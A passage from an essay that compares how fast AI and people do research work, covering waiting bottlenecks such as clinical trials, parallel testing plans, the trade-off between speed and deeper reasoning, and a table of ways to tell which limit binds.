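| 40% | 2.2 | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the project with 40% waiting originally took a year, 4.8 months were waiting and 7.2 months were thinking. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would need about two days for the thinking. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than two days, while halving the waiting would save 2.4 months. People have to wait for the same experiments, so waiting limits the AI's advantage but doesn't make it slower than a person, unless it needs approvals that a person doesn't.

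Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than progress in AI itself does. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If trials took eight of the ten years needed to develop a drug, development would take eight years even if the thinking were instant. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the changes will take decades rather than months or years.

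The wait could get shorter, though. Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as the starting point for analysis, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and whether regulators could work differently. Better planning can also save time. Suppose one of 16 compounds has a useful effect, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about eight weeks on average. If a laboratory can test mixtures, it can rule out half the remaining compounds each week and finish in four. With enough equipment, it could test all 16 separately at the same time and finish in one week.

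None of these plans makes the test shorter than a week. An accurate simulation might, but simulations can also be slow, like the one with a trillion steps. Some results also take time to appear. Doctors can't learn in a month how patients will be after five years unless an early sign predicts it. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* expected chips to make AI a million times faster than a brain, but thought the physical world would limit research to much lower speeds.

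### Spending speed on deeper thought

When hardware becomes ten times faster, users can get the same answer in a tenth of the time or let the AI think ten times as much. If they keep choosing more thought, an AI's hardest work will stay slow while its easy work becomes almost instant.

Suppose AI becomes ten times faster each year at producing work of a given quality, and users are willing to wait up to ten hours. Three tasks might then develop like this:

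| Task | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Medium | Too slow to use | 10 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Hard | Too slow to use | Too slow to use | 10 hours | 1 hour |

Someone who timed only the hardest task that people used AI for would see no improvement in the first three years, even though any one task would get ten times faster every year after it first appeared. Both would be correct measurements of core reasoning, but the first is of a task that keeps changing.

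Speed ratios are meant to compare people and machines at equal quality. An AI that spends a day writing something better than a person could write in a year isn't slow, even if it could have written a worse version in a minute. Extra thinking time lowers the ratio only when the AI needs it to match human quality.

There are also limits to how long users will want an AI to think. GPT-6 Astra gained only two points on the Intelligence Index when it thought for more than twice as long, and many people would prefer the faster answer. But for a valuable problem, even a small chance of a better answer can justify the wait. A company looking for a new drug might let an AI think for a week.

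### How to tell which limit matters

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same model on faster hardware, then running more copies of it, and recording how long it spends reasoning and how long it spends waiting during each task. They would also need to time people on the same tasks, because a limit can slow a machine down without making it slower than a person.

| Possible limit | What it slows | What would show that it is binding |
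|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence | Core reasoning | More copies don't shorten the work, and faster chips and shortcuts still leave the machine slower than people |
| Exponential search | Core reasoning | The machine's time grows faster than a person's as problems get harder, even with newer models |
| Waiting | Only the finished task | The reasoning takes less time but the finishing date hardly changes, even with better planning and simulation |
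| Deeper thought | Core reasoning, by the user's choice | Users keep choosing longer reasoning, and at lower effort the work falls below the human standard |

Cerebras's comparison of two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial test of this kind, and it suggested that delays outside the model were already significant. It had no human baseline, so it can't show whether those delays left the model slower than a person.

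We have less evidence about how the speed ratio changes with difficulty. In METR's 2024 test of research problems, experts overtook agents when both had more time, as we would expect if the agents were worse at choosing what to try. But the agents may also have struggled to keep track of a long project, and they are now two years old. A new test would have to record when each person and agent first reached a given score, not only their scores when time ran out.
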